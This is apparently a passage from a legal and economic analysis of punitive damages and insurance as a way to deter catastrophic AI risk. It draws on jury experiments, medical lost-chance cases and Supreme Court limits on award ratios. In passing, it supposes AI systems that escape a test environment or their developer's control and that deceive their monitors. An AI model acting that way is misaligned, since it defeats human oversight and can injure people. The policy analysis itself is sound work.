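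The insurers Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI losses. A developer with $500 million of cover and no other assets would expect to pay about $270 million under the illustrative range, or three cents for each dollar of expected harm. For now, deterrence therefore depends mainly on developers' own assets. A developer with a high market value may still be unable to pay, because that value partly reflects expected profits that could disappear after a serious incident.

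Developers also have little reason to buy more insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the illustrative range would cost at least $8.7 billion, but a risk-neutral developer with $10 billion expects to pay only $2.9 billion without it. Two-thirds of the premium would go toward damages that the developer would otherwise avoid paying by going bankrupt. Even the risk-averse developer in the earlier table would not buy full cover, because it would pay at most $4.4 billion to avoid the risk.

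A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken it if they cannot. Compulsory insurance can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities. An insurer can check whether a developer ran a safety test more easily than whether its engineers took the result seriously, so compulsory insurance might improve some precautions and weaken others.

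Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broader strict liability would substantially raise the total cost of insurance, because companies' policies would pay for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers. This is a reason for caution about ordinary compensation, but it applies less to punitive damages for catastrophe risk, which no victim's health policy covers.

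*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Such an insurer would have more reason than any one developer to pay for safety research that benefits them all. But it could not spread the risk very widely, because there are only a few leading developers. If it had five members and each faced one award from the illustrative range, it would owe $43 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $42 billion even if the juries' errors were independent.

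## How reliably juries turn judgments into dollars

The effect of random errors depends on their size and on whether juries share them. Researchers have studied both in experiments on ordinary punitive damages, where jurors do not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Agreement about blame but not about money

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agree about how badly a company has behaved but disagree about how much it should pay. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and described the experiment in a companion paper for lawyers, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). Each participant read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury, and was told to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensatory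 damages. The accounts came in 28 versions, which varied the company's size and sometimes the severity of the injury.

One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The third group named a sum in dollars.

Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment the defendants deserved. The typical correlation between two such groups was 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. Women were slightly more severe than men.

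The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median as the verdict. They did this twice for each of the 28 cases, using new juries the second time, and compared the two sets of verdicts. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. Juries of 30 people would have raised the correlation for dollars to 0.80.

| Case | Average punishment rating | Median award | Range covering 95% of simulated juries |
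|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, severe injury, large company | 5.14 | $2 million | $500,000 to $15 million |
| Joan, severe injury, medium company | 5.03 | $900,000 | $200,000 to $3 million |
| Thomas, large company | 4.95 | $560,000 | $200,000 to $2.75 million |
| Susan, large company | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Jack, severe injury, large company | 1.24 | $0 | $0 to $350,000 |

Two juries hearing Joan's case against the large company could easily give awards that differ by a factor of 30. If the clinical trial produced the same proportional spread around a median of $2 billion, the awards would range from $500 million to $15 billion.

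These participants read only a few paragraphs, while real jurors spend days on one case and hear lawyers for both sides. All the cases concerned defective products, and the researchers warn that people might agree less about other kinds of wrongdoing. Exxon funded the study, and large companies benefit from evidence that juries are erratic, though the researchers state that Exxon is not responsible for their conclusions.

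### A scale with no reference point

Sunstein and colleagues explain the scattered awards with an idea from perception research. When psychologists ask people to rate how loud a noise is, they usually play a standard noise first and give it a number, such as 5. This reference point is called a modulus. Without one, each listener makes up their own scale. One might rate two noises at 200 and 500, while another rates the same noises at 10 and 25. They agree that the second noise is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

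Jurors set punitive damages on a scale where zero dollars has a clear meaning but there is no upper end, and nobody tells them what a typical case is worth. Two jurors may therefore agree that one company behaved five times as badly as another and still differ by millions of dollars on what each company should pay.

Weil's formula asks jurors for a probability, and they may have the same trouble with very low probabilities as with dollars. A probability cannot exceed 100%, but there is no smallest probability above zero. A juror who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could express that as 1 in 100 or as 1 in 10 million, and may have no feeling for the difference.

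### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them examples of rare events, such as a person's 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a random newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Respondents now filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

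The respondents learned nothing about AI between giving the first figure and the second, but the change would cut the award for a $1 trillion harm from $20 billion to about $33,000, a factor of about 600,000.

The second answers are not obviously better. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, said that after his team later removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Percentages can instead overstate the risk people have in mind. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

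In a trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer could state the risk as a percentage, and the company's lawyer could compare it to the odds of being struck by lightning. Jurors would also hear from experts, whose figures might keep the jurors' own estimates from shifting so far. Karger's team had not tested whether the same effect occurs in experts and superforecasters, though one employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to be smaller for them.

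A court could reduce the problem by asking every jury the question in the same form. Researchers can test which form works best by asking about rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some forms produce more accurate answers. But a form that works for bee stings may not work for an event that has never happened.

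### What the plaintiffs ask for

Jurors who lack a reference point may use the plaintiff's demand as one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is the subject of Chapman and Bornstein's 1996 paper *The More You Ask For, The More You Get*. In an experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, awards rose with the amount the plaintiff demanded. Awards were also higher when the plaintiff lived in the jurors' own community. Sunstein and colleagues think a demand affects the dollar figure directly, without making jurors more eager to punish.

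Plaintiffs in an AI case could ask for billions and justify the request with a formula. Suppose the evidence alone would lead a jury to award $2 billion, but the jury moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the plaintiffs request. A request for $20 billion raises the award to $3.8 billion, and a request for $200 billion raises it to $21.8 billion. The company can lower the award by much less. If it argues for an award of zero and the jury moves a tenth of the way there, the award is still $1.8 billion.

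The one-tenth is invented, and jurors might dismiss an outlandish request instead of moving their award towards it. But juries do sometimes award enormous sums. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a book on how juries decide, mentions an award of $144.8 billion against tobacco companies.

Anchoring weakens deterrence. If awards depend on what plaintiffs' lawyers request, a developer that halves its risk will not halve the damages it expects to pay unless those lawyers also halve their demands.

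### What deliberation does

Members of the simulated juries never talked to each other. The researchers used the median juror's figure as the verdict because earlier experiments suggested that it predicts a group's decision fairly well. Discussion might make verdicts more reliable by moving extreme jurors towards the middle.

Later experiments found, to the contrary, that deliberation makes awards both larger and more variable. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of the book that reports the experiments, lists this among the book's main findings. The experiments involved more than 600 mock juries and more than 8,000 people eligible for jury service, according to Harvard Law School.

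These are different problems for Weil because greater variability adds to the noise, while the increase in size is a bias that every jury shares, so more trials would not average it out. A legislature could in principle correct for that bias if it knew the size. But these juries were expressing disapproval in dollars, and discussion might affect probability estimates differently.

Real juries can also award very different amounts in identical cases. Harvard Law School describes two such cases against BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

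### Whether jurors would accept the purpose of the award

Weil's formula also assumes that jurors will set damages to deter, even when the result seems out of proportion to the company's guilt. Two studies in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, suggest that many would resist.

Economists think that penalties should be higher when a wrongdoer is less likely to be caught, to make up for the cases that go unpunished. In one study, participants read about injury cases that were identical except for the chance that anyone would detect the wrong, and they awarded no more when detection was unlikely. In a second study, researchers described official policies of raising penalties when detection is unlikely and lowering them when it is likely, and substantial majorities rejected the policies.

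In *Outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein looks back on this work and calls people "intuitive retributivists", who punish according to how outraged they are. In the 1998 experiment, the severity of the injury and the size of the company also affected awards. The average award was $1,171,251 when the customer's injury was severe and $727,599 when it was milder.

Both patterns would distort awards for near-misses. Jurors who respond to the victims' injuries will award too little for a catastrophe that did not happen. Jurors who want the award to be large enough to punish a large company will charge it more than a small one for the same risk. A company could also greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe without making its treatment of the clinical trial patients any less outrageous.

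The evidence is indirect, however. Exposing millions of people to a risk of death makes a company's conduct worse in a way that a low chance of detection does not, and jurors might be quite willing to punish a company for it. They might award far more than the expected harm, because outrage at risking people's lives may not depend on whether the odds were 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

### Evidence from real verdicts

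Experiments may exaggerate how erratic juries are. In a 1997 study of real punitive awards, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that critics had overstated how unpredictable the awards were. On a logarithmic scale, the awards roughly followed a bell curve, and objective features of the cases, such as the compensatory award, predicted them rather well. The economist Mitchell Polinsky examined the same data and disagreed.

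The experiment by Kahneman and colleagues could not have detected this pattern, because compensatory damages were $200,000 in every case. Real jurors may use the victim's loss as the reference point that the participants lacked.

Sunstein and colleagues accept Eisenberg's results but reply that the parties live in "a world of dollars, not of log dollars". Suppose the features of a case predict an award of $2 billion, and the actual award is within a factor of five of that about two-thirds of the time. This is a respectable prediction on a logarithmic scale, but about one company in three would owe less than $400 million or more than $10 billion, so a company could still be unable to budget for its award. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is about $7.3 billion, because very high awards raise the average more than very low ones lower it.

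Weil's formula would also remove the link between punitive damages and compensation, which is much of what makes real awards predictable. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and they would still be $2 billion if the patients' injuries had cost half as much. If jurors relied on the usual link, they would award far too little, but without it they would have no past verdicts to guide them.

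How often juries award punitive damages also varies by location. A study of 47 counties in eleven states found that juries in some counties awarded them in about a quarter of the cases that plaintiffs won, while juries in other counties awarded them in none. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of case each county hears. But AI developers sell the same system everywhere, so plaintiffs' lawyers would have good reason to choose a generous county.

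Judges correct some of the worst errors by reducing excessive awards, and Sunstein and colleagues note that a significant share of punitive awards do not survive appeal. Judges rarely increase awards that are too low. In federal courts, the constitutional right to a jury trial prevents them from doing so, and in states that allow increases, judges seldom increase punitive damages.

When judges cut high awards but don't raise low ones, awards become less extreme, but the average can end up too low. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion, so the average is correct. If judges cut every $3.8 billion award to $2 billion, the average falls to $1.1 billion. If juries tend to award too much, as the deliberation experiments suggest, the same practice could bring the average closer to the correct figure.

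### Reference cases

The most direct way to address jurors' lack of a reference point is to give them one. Michael Saks and colleagues tested this in an experiment on damages for pain and suffering. They told some participants the average award for similar injuries, others the range that covered 80% of such awards, and others the awards in four similar cases. Sunstein and colleagues report that each kind of information made awards much less variable.

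Comparing cases also helps jurors tell serious ones from mild ones. In the Texas experiment, participants who saw a case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of the scale, and they used more of the scale once they had seen others. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people who judge cases in isolation produce a pattern of outcomes that they would reject if they saw it as a whole.

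Courts have no past AI awards to show a jury. A legislature could write hypothetical cases and assign each a dollar amount, perhaps $50 million for a system that escapes a test environment and does nothing further, and $2 billion for one that deceives its monitors and injures people. Juries would then only have to decide where the defendant's case falls among them. This would make awards vary less between juries and reduce the influence of the amount the plaintiffs demand. But if the legislature's amounts were ten times too high, every jury's award would be about ten times too high.

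### Formulas that the jury only fills in

Another remedy is to stop asking juries for dollar amounts. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors could instead rate the punishment a company deserves from 0 to 6, and a formula based on a large public survey could convert the rating into money. In 25 of the 28 cases in their own data, the converted ratings came closer than the juries' dollar awards to what the whole sample would have awarded. In the typical case, the juries' awards had more than twice the error of the converted ratings. For the version of Joan's case with a medium-sized company and a severe injury, converting ratings reduced the average error from $913,481 to $402,414.

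The method successfully predicts what the public would award, but that may be very different from the expected harm. If the public punishes according to outrage, awards set by the formula will also reflect outrage, though more consistently. Companies could then predict their damages better without having any more reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Under a formula better suited to Weil's purpose, the jury would estimate the risk. It could choose one of several probability bands, and a statute could set the award for each. With the cost fixed at $1 trillion, a jury that chose the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would award $391 million, the average for that band in the illustrative range. The statute would prevent arithmetic errors and disagreements about the cost, and the plaintiffs would have no dollar figure to request. But it would not help the jury choose the right band, and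 choosing the next band up would multiply the award by ten. The list of bands would also influence the answer, just as the list of rare events did in the public survey. If the list went no lower than one in a million, jurors who thought the risk negligible might all choose the lowest band.

### Judges who set the amount

In a criminal trial, the jury usually decides whether the defendant is guilty and the judge decides the sentence. Sunstein and colleagues ask whether punitive damages should work the same way, and note that by 1997 Connecticut, Kansas and Ohio already had judges set the amount. They also consider having an administrative agency set it.

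Judges can compare a case with others they have heard or read about, and they could explain in writing how they reached a probability, which would make errors easier to find on appeal. They may also be more willing than jurors to apply a formula meant to deter. These advantages would be smaller at first in AI cases, because few judges would have seen one. A judge also decides alone, while a jury's verdict draws on 12 opinions, and the simulated juries became more consistent as they grew. An agency that reviewed every near-miss could gain experience faster than any court, and could use a panel to combine several opinions.

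None of these remedies resolves the experts' disagreement. Even a judge who was immune to anchoring and converted every judgment into dollars perfectly would face the whole illustrative range and have to choose between a median award of $316 million and a mean award of $8.7 billion.

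## How courts have priced chances of harm before

Judges and juries have set damages for a chance of harm before, mostly in medical cases. Like Weil, they multiplied a probability by a loss, but their probabilities came from records of thousands of patients.

### Lost chances of survival

If a doctor misses a cancer that would probably have killed the patient anyway, the family cannot prove that the mistake more likely than not caused the death. Under the traditional rule, the family receives full damages if the patient had a 51% chance of survival and nothing if the chance was 49%.

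The Supreme Court of Washington's *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983) was an early departure from that rule. Leslie Herskovits's health cooperative gave him cough medicine for a persistent cough. An outside doctor's examination led to a diagnosis of lung cancer about six months after the cooperative should have found it. That doctor testified that 39% of patients survive five years with a stage 1 tumour and 25% with a stage 2 tumour, which Herskovits had by the time he was diagnosed.

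Six of the nine justices let his widow's case continue, for different reasons. Two would have let a jury decide whether the added risk had caused the death. Four, led by Justice Pearson, treated the lost chance as the injury. The widow could prove that injury to the usual standard, and they would have made the damages proportional to the chance lost. The Supreme Court of Washington later noted that no opinion had won five votes.

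The doctor never said how likely it was that the tumour had been at stage 1 when the cooperative missed it. If it was equally likely to have been at stage 1 or stage 2, the delay reduced Herskovits's chance of survival by 7 percentage points instead of 14. Pearson acknowledged that 14 was a maximum and would still have let the claim go ahead.

Justice Brachtenbach dissented because he thought statistics could not prove causation without evidence connecting them to the particular patient. He imagined a town with three blue cabs, all owned by one company, and one yellow cab. A cab of unknown colour hits a pedestrian. There is a 75% chance that it was blue, but if that were enough for liability, the blue company would have to pay for every accident involving an unidentified cab. An AI developer could make the same objection to an award based on forecasts of the risk from all AI.

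The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* sets out how to calculate the damages. The jury decides what the family would receive if the doctor had caused the death outright, then multiplies that by the reduction in the patient's chance of survival. In the court's example, full damages are $600,000 and the negligence reduces the chance from 45% to 15%:

$600,000 × (0.45 − 0.15) = $180,000

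Kimiyoshi Matsuyama died of stomach cancer after his doctor had spent years treating him for lesser complaints. The jury put full damages at $875,000 and his original chance of survival at 37.5%, and awarded the product, $328,125. The trial judge had forgotten to ask the jury what chance of survival remained after the negligence. Witnesses put it between zero and 5%. If it was 5%, the award would have been $284,375.

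The experts also disagreed about the original chance of survival. For a cancer at the stage the jury chose, the family's expert put the survival rate at 30% to 50%, and the doctor's expert put it at 25% to 40%. The award would have been $218,750 if the jury had used the lowest of these figures and $437,500 if it had used the highest. The disagreement could therefore change the award by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 100,000 for the illustrative range.

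The doctor's lawyers called these percentages speculative. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that the size of a probability is a separate matter from how confidently anyone can estimate it. Survival rates come from data that doctors collect and rely on in treating patients, so a finding of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51%. In 1934 the court had ruled for a doctor in a similar case because nothing showed that the patient would probably have recovered, but it now cited advances in medical statistics as a reason to allow such claims. It limited its ruling to medical malpractice for the time being, partly because reliable evidence about lost chances is harder to find elsewhere. Courts could likewise come to accept probability estimates for AI if evaluations improve.

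### The English refusal

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered nearly the same percentages and refused, by three votes to two, to award damages. A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump was harmless. The nine-month delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the course of Gregg's disease had definite causes, even if nobody knew them. He thought the apparent chance reflected only this ignorance, which courts handle by requiring the claimant to prove his case. Awarding damages when negligence was merely a possible cause of harm would, he thought, have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, so Parliament should decide whether to allow it.

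English courts award damages for some lost chances. In 1911 a woman recovered damages because the organisers of a beauty contest had deprived her of her chance to win. Hoffmann suggested that courts may treat such cases differently partly because the outcome depended on other people's choices, which judges regard as free rather than fixed in advance. An AI catastrophe would not fit neatly into either category, because it would depend both on how the system worked and on whether people stopped it.

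Baroness Hale was more concerned about predictability. Under the existing rule, a patient whose doctor's negligence probably caused the loss of his leg receives its full value, say £100,000. If courts priced the chance instead, a patient who had a 90% chance of keeping the leg with proper care would receive £90,000, and one who had a 20% chance would receive £20,000. Almost every negligent doctor would owe something. Trials would need more complicated expert evidence, and patients and insurers would find the results harder to predict. Hale also pointed out that Gregg was still alive, so the worst had not happened.

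Lord Nicholls, dissenting, found it irrational to compensate a patient for losing a 55% chance but not a 45% chance. But he would have awarded damages only for significant losses, such as losing a one in three or one in four chance altogether, and he warned courts against giving percentages "a spurious degree of precision". The clinical trial's 0.2% would be far too small to qualify under his approach.

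### Risks of a future injury

Other patients have sued over injuries that might still happen. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a doctor had damaged Ann Petriello's intestine during an operation, and a surgeon had to remove about a foot of it. One expert, citing two studies, said she had an 8% to 16% chance of a future bowel obstruction. Another called the chance "very remote". The Supreme Court of Connecticut held that a jury could compensate her in proportion to the risk. If an obstruction would do $100,000 of harm, she would receive between $8,000 and $16,000 under the first expert's estimate.

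Petriello could sue only once and had to do so within three years, which influenced the court. If she received nothing for the risk and the obstruction came later, she could not return to court. This reasoning supports Weil's argument, since nobody could return to court after human extinction either.

Diane Dillon's surgeon left nine centimetres of a catheter inside her, and it lodged in her heart. In *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), doctors' estimates of her risk of infection ranged from nearly zero to 20%, and they put her risk of an irregular heartbeat below 5%. The jury awarded $500,000 for the increased risk of future injuries, but the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial on that amount. The court allowed damages for a future injury that is unlikely to happen, as long as the award reflects the injury's probability, according to LexPlug's *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital*, a guide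 for law students.

Without that requirement, nobody could tell what the jury had decided. Its award implied a future injury worth $2.5 million if the jury thought the risk was 20%, but $50 million if it thought the risk was 1%.

New Jersey's courts were stricter. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, chemicals from a town landfill had leaked into the wells of 339 residents. At least four of the chemicals cause cancer, but the residents had no figure for how much their risk had risen. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to compensate them for what it later called an "unquantified enhanced risk of disease" (1989). It did restore the jury's award of $8.2 million for annual medical checks, or about $24,000 per resident. Doctors could explain why the checks were necessary and what they would cost without knowing the probability of cancer.

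In the 1989 decision, *Mauro v. Raymark*, a man who had breathed asbestos at work could recover for medical checks and for his reasonable fear of cancer. He could not recover for the risk of cancer itself, because he had not shown that he would probably develop it. Unlike Petriello, he could sue again if he developed cancer.

Illinois has also limited who can claim. The state's highest court refused to make Chicago pay for medical monitoring of residents who said that work on the city's water mains had put them at risk, according to The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020). Unlike Dillon, who had a piece of plastic in her heart, the residents had no present physical injury.

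A court could adapt the New Jersey award to AI by making a developer pay for independent monitoring of its system after a near-miss. The cost would be easy to prove, and the money would reduce the risk directly. But the developer would pay the same $20 million for monitoring whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in ten, so this would do little to make developers more careful beforehand.

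### Why an AI near-miss is harder to price

Even in *Herskovits*, where the expert left out a probability, the court relied on survival rates for each stage of the disease, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

The chances in the medical cases were also large enough to limit how far a jury could underestimate them. No probability can exceed 100%, so an estimate of 37.5% can be too low by a factor of at most 2.7, while an estimate of 0.2% can be too low by a factor of 500. An Illinois appeals court said that even a 1% chance of losing a foot should count, but that is five times the 0.2% probability in the clinical trial.

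The size of the loss was easier to calculate because the victim was identified. An economist testified that Matsuyama would have contributed $623,460 to his household if he had lived and worked as long as expected. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit, and the jury would have to guess how many there would have been.

Finally, Herskovits and Matsuyama had died, and Petriello and Dillon were still in danger, whereas the catastrophe that an AI near-miss could have become can no longer happen. If doctors had established before the trial that Petriello's bowel would never become obstructed, she might have recovered for her earlier fear but not for the risk. The patients in the clinical trial are in much the same position. If the developer still uses the system with the same defect, some risk remains, but ordering the developer to withdraw the system would address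 that risk better than damages would.

Because of these differences, a court is unlikely to award *compensation* for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Punitive damages have a different purpose, and courts have been more willing to consider harm that never happened when setting them.

### Potential harm and punitive damages

In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million in *TXO v. Alliance*, although the compensatory damages were only $19,000. TXO, an energy company, had used a worthless deed to cast doubt on Alliance's rights to oil and gas, to try to avoid paying royalties. Alliance's only loss was the cost of defending its rights in court.

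Three justices joined an opinion that compared the award with the harm TXO would have done if its scheme had succeeded. The opinion borrowed an example of what Weil would call a near-miss from the West Virginia court that heard the case. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by luck hits only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

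The three justices also did not require a precise figure for the potential harm. Alliance put its possible loss at between $5 million and $8.3 million, but the justices said they would have upheld the award even if the true figure was only $1 million. Their acceptance of this roughly eightfold range resembles the tolerance for uncertain amounts in *Story Parchment*.

But the justices in TXO did not have to estimate a small probability. TXO intended its scheme to succeed, and the justices considered the loss Alliance would have suffered if it had, without discounting for the chance of failure. Earlier decisions had spoken of harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct. Someone who shoots into a crowd is quite likely to hit a person, whereas an AI system with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe probably will not cause one.

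Three years later, in *BMW v. Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court for the first time struck down a punitive award as unconstitutionally large. BMW had sold Ira Gore a repainted car as new, and an Alabama jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages for a $4,000 loss. Alabama's highest court halved the award, which was still 500 times Gore's loss. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. It distinguished *TXO* because the award there was no more than about ten times the potential harm, while BMW's policy had not threatened Gore with any further loss.

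*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the limit more specific. State Farm had refused to settle a claim against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. By the time the case reached the Court, the jury's award stood at $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court said that few awards with a punitive-to-compensatory ratio above single digits would be constitutional, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, a ratio of 1 to 1 might be the most allowed. The Utah court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million, roughly nine times the compensation.

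### What a ratio ceiling does to sensitivity

Suppose a court applies a ceiling of 9 to 1 to the clinical trial and counts only the harm that the patients suffered. Their compensatory damages are $10 million, so the largest possible punitive award is $90 million. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil's formula reaches that amount at a probability of

$90 million / $1 trillion = 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000

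Any higher probability gives the same award. If the company's expert said 0.02% and the plaintiffs' expert said 2%, the jury would not need to choose between them. In the illustrative range, about 61% of the possible probabilities give an award of $90 million. The highest possible award is 90 times the lowest, instead of 100,000 times.

Because of the ceiling, most of the disagreement about what courts should do with the probability would also not affect the award. The median, the mean, the 95th percentile and both versions of minimax regret all produce figures well above $90 million, so the award would be the same under each. A court that awarded only what the plaintiffs had proved with 75% confidence would still award $18 million.

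This predictability greatly weakens deterrence. With the illustrative range, the company would pay about one cent for each dollar of expected harm, even if the jury used the mean. If the probability were known to be 0.2%, the company would have to reduce it by a factor of more than 22 before the award fell, so a safeguard that cut the risk by nine-tenths would leave the award unchanged.

Under the ceiling, the award depends mainly on how badly the near-miss happened to hurt people:

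| Compensatory damages | Ceiling at 9 to 1 | Probability at which the award stops rising | Share of the illustrative range above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $900,000 | Below one in a million | 100% |
| $1 million | $9 million | 1 in 111,000 | 81% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 1 in 11,000 | 61% |
| $100 million | $900 million | 1 in 1,100 | 41% |
| $1 billion | $9 billion | 1 in 111 | 21% |

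If an AI system escaped its developer's control but did only $100,000 of damage, the punitive award would be at most $900,000, whatever the system might have done next. In the clinical trial, the company would save ten dollars for each dollar of injury it prevented, one in compensation and nine in punitive damages. It would therefore have a strong reason to prevent ordinary injuries and little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Weil's elasticity terms are meant to avoid this problem, but they cannot if the ceiling fixes the total.

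If the court held the company to a ratio of 1 to 1 because $10 million is a substantial sum, the largest award would be $10 million. Every probability above 1 in 100,000, which covers four-fifths of the illustrative range, would lead to that same award.

### Counting potential harm in the ratio

Plaintiffs could ask the court to compare the award with potential harm, as in *TXO*. If the court adds the expected cost of the catastrophe to the patients' injuries, the ceiling in the clinical trial becomes

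9 × ($10 million + 0.002 × $1 trillion) = $18.1 billion

Weil's $2 billion award is well below the new ceiling. The formula's award can never exceed that ceiling, because the ceiling always includes nine times the expected harm. So the award again changes with every change in the probability, and can fall anywhere from $1 million to $100 billion.

The ratio then does little to correct mistakes. If the jury wrongly puts the probability at 2%, the award rises to $20 billion, but a judge who accepts that probability will also raise the ceiling almost tenfold, so the ratio of punitive damages to total harm stays just below 1. A judge who made a separate estimate of 0.2% would reduce the award only to $18.1 billion. The ceiling would therefore reduce an award only if the jury's estimate were more than about nine times too high, and the reduced award would still be about nine times too large.

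*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes it doubtful that courts could count all this harm. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, because the company cannot defend itself against those people's claims and the jury would have to speculate about how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. The Court added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was "harm potentially caused the plaintiff".

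Weil's supporters could reply that the clinical trial company injured nobody outside the lawsuit, so the award would punish it for creating a risk rather than for harming others. The Court did allow juries to consider risk to the public when deciding how reprehensible a company's conduct was. Justice Stevens, dissenting, saw no difference between that and punishing the company for harm to others. But the Court's concern about speculation applies even more strongly to a catastrophe that never happened, and Weil's formula calculates the award directly from the harm to strangers.

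If courts count only the potential harm to the plaintiffs, the ceiling would still be about $90 million. A $1 trillion catastrophe could mean 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. If the victims were spread randomly among eight billion people, the 100 patients' combined share of the expected loss would be only $12,500, even if the catastrophe were certain.

Extinction is different because it would kill all the patients. At $10 million per life, their potential loss is $1 billion. A court that did not discount that loss for its probability, just as the justices in *TXO* did not discount Alliance's loss, would allow $9.1 billion. A court that multiplied it by 0.2% would add only $2 million to the patients' injuries and allow $108 million. In the second case, the probability would again affect the amount allowed, but only slightly.

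A legislature could not abolish these limits, because they come from the Constitution's due process guarantee. It could set large civil penalties for exposing the public to catastrophic risk, which would give judges a reason to accept larger punitive awards under the third test in *Gore*. It could also charge developers a fee before training, as Trout proposes, since the rulings on ratios concern punitive damages, not fees.
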